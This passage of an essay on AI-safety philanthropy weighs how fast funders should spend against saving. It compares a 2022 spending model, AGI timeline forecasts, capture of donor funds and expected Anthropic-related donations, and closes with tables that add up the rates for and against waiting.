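The exponents on x and y represent diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending produces 23% more research, because 2^0.3 is 1.23, and doubling spending on influence produces 15% more influence. Research goes out of date at 3% a year. Influence fades at 25% a year, because the companies the funder influences may fall behind. Influence also gets more expensive as more groups compete for it. Cook and Corlouer guessed that by 2022 a dollar bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 2% as much.

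They then combine research and influence into one number, preparedness (S), so that plenty of one only partly makes up for a lack of the other. If AGI arrives in a given year, the chance that it goes well is

1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

where l and S₀ depend on how hard the funder thinks the problem is. This is an S-shaped curve. Extra preparedness hardly helps at the bottom, helps a great deal in the middle and hardly helps again at the top. In their medium case the chance of success was 10% if AGI had arrived in 2022. Finally, they weight each year's chance of success by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, apply a 2% discount rate for other catastrophes, and have a computer search for the spending schedule with the highest total.

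The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI expected by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3%. The bottom row has the widest spread because the curve is S-shaped. A funder who faces a hard problem and a near deadline has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with decades left does better to save until she can afford to reach it. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule improved the outcome by 39% in the medium case with AGI expected by 2030, but by less than 2% in the hard case with AGI expected by 2050.

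These numbers deserve less trust than the directions of the effects. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each for "at least five minutes", sometimes no longer. When he later replaced most of his single guesses with ranges, the best constant spending rate was only 4% to 6% a year, or about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards if the rate could change once. He ran few samples and called those results preliminary.

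### Which input does capture resemble?

Capture isn't in the model, but it would act much like three of the inputs.

The risk of total capture would act like a higher discount rate, as in the Ramsey formula. Cook and Corlouer tried rates of 0.5%, 2% and 5%, and found that the funder should spend more at the start when the rate is higher. Adding a 3% hazard of total capture to their 2% rate gives the 5% case. This somewhat exaggerates the effect of capture, because their discount rate covers catastrophes that make all earlier safety work useless, while research the funder has already paid for would survive the capture of her savings.

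Leakage, a small loss every year, would resemble slower growth of capital. In the model's best-guess scenario, the field's money grows by 20% a year at first, falling to 8.5%. With growth of 10% falling to 5%, or a steady 5%, the best spending rate was lower but still above what funders were spending. Leakage of 3% a year would only reduce growth from 20% to 17%, a much smaller change, so it is a weak reason to spend more slowly in this model.

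This direction is a little surprising, because the Ramsey formula implies the opposite. An exponent of 0.3 on research spending corresponds to n = 0.7 in the formula, and when n is below 1, leakage should make a funder spend faster. The S-shaped curve probably explains the difference, because a funder who expects to be poorer has to save for longer to reach its steep part. Cook and Corlouer get the same result when they cut the funder's starting capital to a tenth.

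The third input is the rate at which research goes out of date, 3% a year. If researchers leave for frontier companies, the field's stock of research shrinks faster, which is more like the capture of grants than the capture of savings.

Cook and Corlouer also calculated how the field's discounted chance of success depends on its starting capital. If the field lost half its money at the outset, that chance would fall from about 0.32 to 0.22, a drop of less than a third, because returns diminish. If it lost nine tenths, the chance would fall to 0.09.

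These results don't count any harm from capture. In the model, the funder's spending doesn't affect when AGI arrives or how fast companies make progress, so captured money is only wasted. By the earlier estimate of k, that is about right for cash today, but it wouldn't be for people or influence.

### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer published the model in October 2022 and assumed that the field had about $4 billion. To get that figure, they added up $32.3 billion of wealth in effective altruism and supposed that roughly 15% would go to AI. More than half of the wealth, $17 billion, belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried and vanished within weeks. At 15%, the rest would have provided about $2.3 billion.

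Since then the total has grown a great deal. If 15% of the three Anthropic pools described earlier went to AI safety, it would receive $39 billion, nearly ten times what the model assumed. Cook and Corlouer also tested a case with ten times the capital. In their model, the funder should then spend a much larger share of it each year, and her discounted chance of success roughly doubles, to 0.67. But no single funder controls the Anthropic money, and most of it is still uncommitted and locked up.

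The model's dates are also out of date. In 2022, a median of 2030 was the short-timeline case, but 2030 is now only about four years away. Anyone who wants a current spending rate should rerun the model with new inputs rather than use one from the table.

### How soon might AGI arrive?

*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) presents a simpler and newer model, which Dickens built to decide how fast to give away the money in his donor-advised fund. He assumes that his money stops mattering after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything, and that he wants to give the same amount every year until then. If he knew the singularity was five years away, he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year, and if it was ten years away, 10%. If he thinks the two dates are equally likely, he budgets half his money for each, so he gives 15% a year for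 five years and then 5% a year for another five.

Dickens replaces the two dates with a probability distribution whose median is seven years. Two distribution shapes both suggest giving about 20% of starting wealth at first and less each year after that.

To add total capture to this, a donor can plan for whichever comes first, the singularity or the loss of the account. In the example with two dates, a capture hazard of 1% a year raises the first year's giving from 15% to 17% of the fund, a hazard of 3% raises it to 20%, and 5% to 23%. Moving the earlier date from five years away to three would have about the same effect as a hazard a little above 4%. For a donor who thinks like Dickens, a plausible capture hazard therefore matters about as much as a two-year disagreement about when AI will arrive.

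Forecasters disagree by much more than two years. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed a median date of October 2032 for the first general AI system. Less than four years earlier, Cook and Corlouer had quoted a Metaculus median of 2040. But *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median of 2050 from its expert panel, assuming AGI arrives this century, and 2047 from people with strong forecasting records. The report's definition of AGI is demanding, since AI must outdo the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Institute also warns, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), that its median expert is probably underestimating progress substantially.

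To compare these dates with a capture hazard, a donor can turn each into a yearly rate. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, the rate is 0.69 divided by the median number of years. Metaculus's six years give about 12% a year, and the experts' 24 years give about 3%. If money is useless after AGI, the donor subtracts this rate from her investment return. At a 7% return, a donor who believes Metaculus loses by waiting even if there is no risk of capture. A donor who believes the experts still gains about 4% a year, so a capture hazard above that would make waiting a loss for her too.

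Early dates also deserve more weight than their probability alone suggests, as Cotton-Barratt explains in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on its safety, so each extra year of work counts for more. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the five decades after that. His colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute gave median guesses that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely, that work done in 2015 was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that it would receive a tenth as much total work. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable. In a second version, where work done now attracts more work later, preparing for the later scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable as preparing for the early one.

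If the two scenarios were equally likely, a cautious assumption given the Metaculus date, the first version would favor early work by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1. But the other guesses are eleven years old, and people have done a lot of work on the early scenario since then.

### When other donors are about to arrive

Another reason to give soon, whenever AGI arrives, is that other donors may give much more later. In December 2025, Kaufman (2025) was deciding whether to donate more than his usual half of his income. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, he expected Anthropic to go public and its employees to start giving on a large scale. He imagined having $200,000 for a charity that will get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. If he splits his money evenly between the two years, the second $100,000 adds 1% to next year's budget. If he gives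 everything now, the second $100,000 adds 9% to this year's.

Kaufman cares less about the exact percentages than about steady growth. Programs take time to expand, so a charity that expects ten times the money next year needs to hire and prepare this year. He regretted not supporting 80,000 Hours more before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

Kaufman allowed that Anthropic might fail, that a listing might take years, or that its employees might fund other things. One commenter put the chance that Anthropic would never go public at 50%. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly in October 2026, as the fortnightly tracker in *Live models and dashboards of anticipated AI wealth* recorded, and its shares began trading in November. That settles Kaufman's doubt about the listing, but the company might still fail or its employees might still fund other things. Another commenter feared that many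 people would become more selfish as they got rich, and would find reasons to keep money they had meant to give.

Another objection to Kaufman is that the largest funders also expect the money. Ideally, they would already have moved their own giving forward until a dollar did equal good in both years, so a small donor would gain nothing by hurrying. They don't seem to have done so. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, which urges safety-minded shareholders to sell most of the stock they plan to donate, estimates that the field spends only a few percent of its wealth each year, partly because so much of that wealth is in shares donors can't sell.

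The same essay argues that a grant can grow like an investment. A young organization that gets money now can recruit sooner, build a reputation and raise more later. A reader illustrated this with invented numbers. He valued $1 for his favorite project now as much as $1.70 for it in a year, so considering only this, he would wait only if he could earn a return above 70%. But he might know of a better project in a year, so he valued $1.40 he could then spend on anything as much as $1.70 reserved for this project. That lowered the return he needed to 40%. Others replied that people learn what works mainly by funding things, so a field that waits will learn less.

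Even far smaller numbers would outweigh most capture hazards. Suppose the good a safety dollar does is inversely proportional to what the field spends that year, as in the estimate of k. If other donors double their giving over five years, the value of her dollar falls by about 14% a year. The drift rates from the records of foundations and committed donors are all lower than that.

### Who would choose the grants?

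The case for hurrying assumes that someone can spend the money well. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving had three people investigating technical safety grants, and Longview Philanthropy, another large adviser, had six people making AI grants. Julian Hazell, who had worked at Coefficient Giving, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI-safety grants.

Whether this would stop the $100 million donor depends on how fast she can make grants. Coefficient Giving's three investigators placed more than $140 million in 2025, up from $40 million the year before, when the team was a third of the size. The team thought the grants did about as much good per dollar as before. Each investigator placed nearly $47 million on average, so two or three more people like them could place all her money in a year. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026)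 describes a fund that made five grants worth a little over $1 million in six months, for work such as testing whether AI models will manipulate users. At that pace $100 million would last more than 40 years, though the fund may have been limited by a shortage of money as well as staff.

In 2022, Cook and Corlouer also noted that funders seemed short of people to vet projects, but they held the returns to spending constant over time in their model. If a few more years of training grantmakers would make each grant better, the funder should spend more slowly at first than in their table.

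A shortage of grantmakers is a poor reason to wait for long, though. When the Anthropic money arrives, the same few people will have to evaluate far more of it, and a donor who waited will be in the queue behind everyone else. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that new funders may not be ready in time, and that existing donors risk little by giving too early compared with giving too late. She could also fund grantmaker training this year. Money saved until a grantmaker is available remains exposed to capture, but at a 3% annual hazard, a two-year delay loses only about 6% of it on average. If the delay makes her grants at least 10% better, it is worth that risk.

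### Saving to buy research from AI

The strongest case for saving is what money may buy later. In Forethought's 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson say they think a philanthropist who expects a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI could multiply her money by 10 to 100 before it begins. She could then hire AI systems that fully replace human researchers, so the shortage of people would no longer limit her. They think she should spend most of the money during that period, on work such as understanding how AI models reach their answers, and they don't believe money becomes useless once AGI arrives.

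Much depends on whether money left over after a safe AGI can still do good. An older toy model of the timing problem assumed it can, and the best spending rate in that model never rose above 5% a year, even with AGI expected within a decade.

MacAskill and Davidson discuss value drift as a drawback of waiting. To prevent it, they consider handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation whose constitution fixes its purpose. They think the case is much weaker for small donors, and $100 million may well count as small compared with the Anthropic pledges. MacAskill also worries that good philanthropy may require learning from events in sequence, which no amount of AI labor could speed up.

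MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of her present philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. In August 2026, the funding platform Manifund replied with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, proposing 30% to 50% instead. Spread over the time left, the two proposals come to about 1.5% and 10% to 18% a year, respectively.

Its main argument is that everyone else who believes in rapid progress already owns AI shares. Suppose a donor could supply half of all philanthropic funding by giving $1 billion this year. If she waits and her money grows tenfold, the $100 billion a year that Manifund expects from others will also grow tenfold, and her $10 billion would be 1% of the total. The $100 billion is a loose figure, and spending at that rate would use up the three Anthropic pools in under three years, but the argument depends only on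 other donors' wealth growing about as fast as hers.

Manifund also doubts the plan because handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve alignment sounds a lot like letting AI take over. It would benefit from spending now, since its proposals include $100 million for its own grant program. Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. He thinks the savings won't do much in either case he expects, because by the time they are spent, humanity will have lost or funding will be abundant. A commenter attributed the disagreement to the two sides' different goals. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, and someone who wants to influence which of them happens has more reason to save money for later.

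A version of MacAskill's view is common among researchers. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports the claim that most of the safety work that matters will happen at the last moment and that today's work is marginal. The essay suggests that people who say this are short of ideas, but it also says their reasoning has some logic. If AI systems simply add their research results to what people have already done, the early work may end up as a tiny part of the total, but if they build on that work, a better starting point improves everything that follows.

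Cook and Corlouer also looked at last-minute spending. If the funder gets six months' warning of AGI and can spend a tenth of her money in that time, her outcome improves by 36%. But they guessed that doubling spending in those months would yield only about 4% more research. To their surprise, the prospect of a warning raised the best spending rate before the warning.

Buying research from AI has another drawback for a donor worried about capture, because the sellers may be the frontier companies. The direct harm from one donor's payment is small. With k at 0.01 or less, even if a company put her entire $100 million into capabilities work, the harm would cancel at most 1% of the good done by the research she bought. The harm would be more significant if the whole field bought research this way, since the $39 billion from the earlier example is about 5% of the capital spending that the four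 largest technology companies planned for 2026.

Dependence on the seller may matter more. A company with the AI systems that do the best research could keep them for its own projects, raise the price or refuse to sell work that might embarrass it. The plan also makes capture harder to recognize. A foundation that buys a billion dollars of AI labor from Anthropic looks much like one that supports Anthropic, and trustees who had come to prefer supporting the company could do so without changing their charter. Buying from several companies, or running openly available models on rented computers, would reduce the dependence if those models were good enough.

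### Adding up the rates

The table puts the main considerations on the same scale. All the rates are continuous, so a donor can add and subtract them.

| Consideration | Rate per year | Favors | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on ordinary investments | 7% | Saving | Bouchard; the historical average for shares is 5.2% |
| Return on AI shares | 23% | Saving | Forethought's tenfold gain, assumed to take ten years |
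| Learning what to fund | 5% | Saving | Assumed |
| Better grants once there are more grantmakers | 10%, for two years | Saving | Assumed |
| AGI around 2032 makes money useless | 12% | Spending | Metaculus, with a constant yearly chance assumed |
| AGI around 2050 makes money useless | 3% | Spending | Forecasting Research Institute, same assumption |
| Other donors' giving doubles in five years | 14% | Spending | Assumed |
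| Other donors' giving doubles in ten years | 7% | Spending | Assumed |
| Capture hazard | 0.3% to 5% | Spending | Low end from 3% drift, a tenth of it assumed to be capture; high end assumed |

The donor's beliefs determine which of these apply. The next table adds them up for four sets of beliefs, with k set to zero and capture included only in the last column. The donor holds ordinary investments unless the row mentions AI shares.

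| What she believes | Gain from waiting a year, before capture | When capture changes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| AGI around 2032 makes money useless, and others' giving doubles in five years | 7 + 5 − 12 − 14 = −14% | Never, since she should spend anyway |
| AGI around 2050 makes money useless, and others' giving stays level | 7 + 5 − 3 = 9% | Only if the hazard is above 9% |
| AGI around 2050 makes money useless, and others' giving doubles in ten years | 7 + 5 − 3 − 7 = 2% | If the hazard is above 2% |
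| Money stays useful after AGI, she holds AI shares, and others' giving grows as fast as the shares | 23 + 5 − 23 = 5% | If the hazard is above 5% |

In the first row, the grantmaker shortage would add 10 points for two years, which still leaves waiting at −4%. In the second, a hazard within the plausible range of 0.3% to 5% is too small to matter. The hazard decides the question in the third row, because the range lies on both sides of the threshold. The fourth row's threshold is 5%, the top of the range, and a hazard that rises with the share price could pass it during a boom. If captured money did as much harm as safety money does good, the three thresholds would halve to 4.5%, 1% and 2.5%, and the second row's threshold would also fall inside the range.
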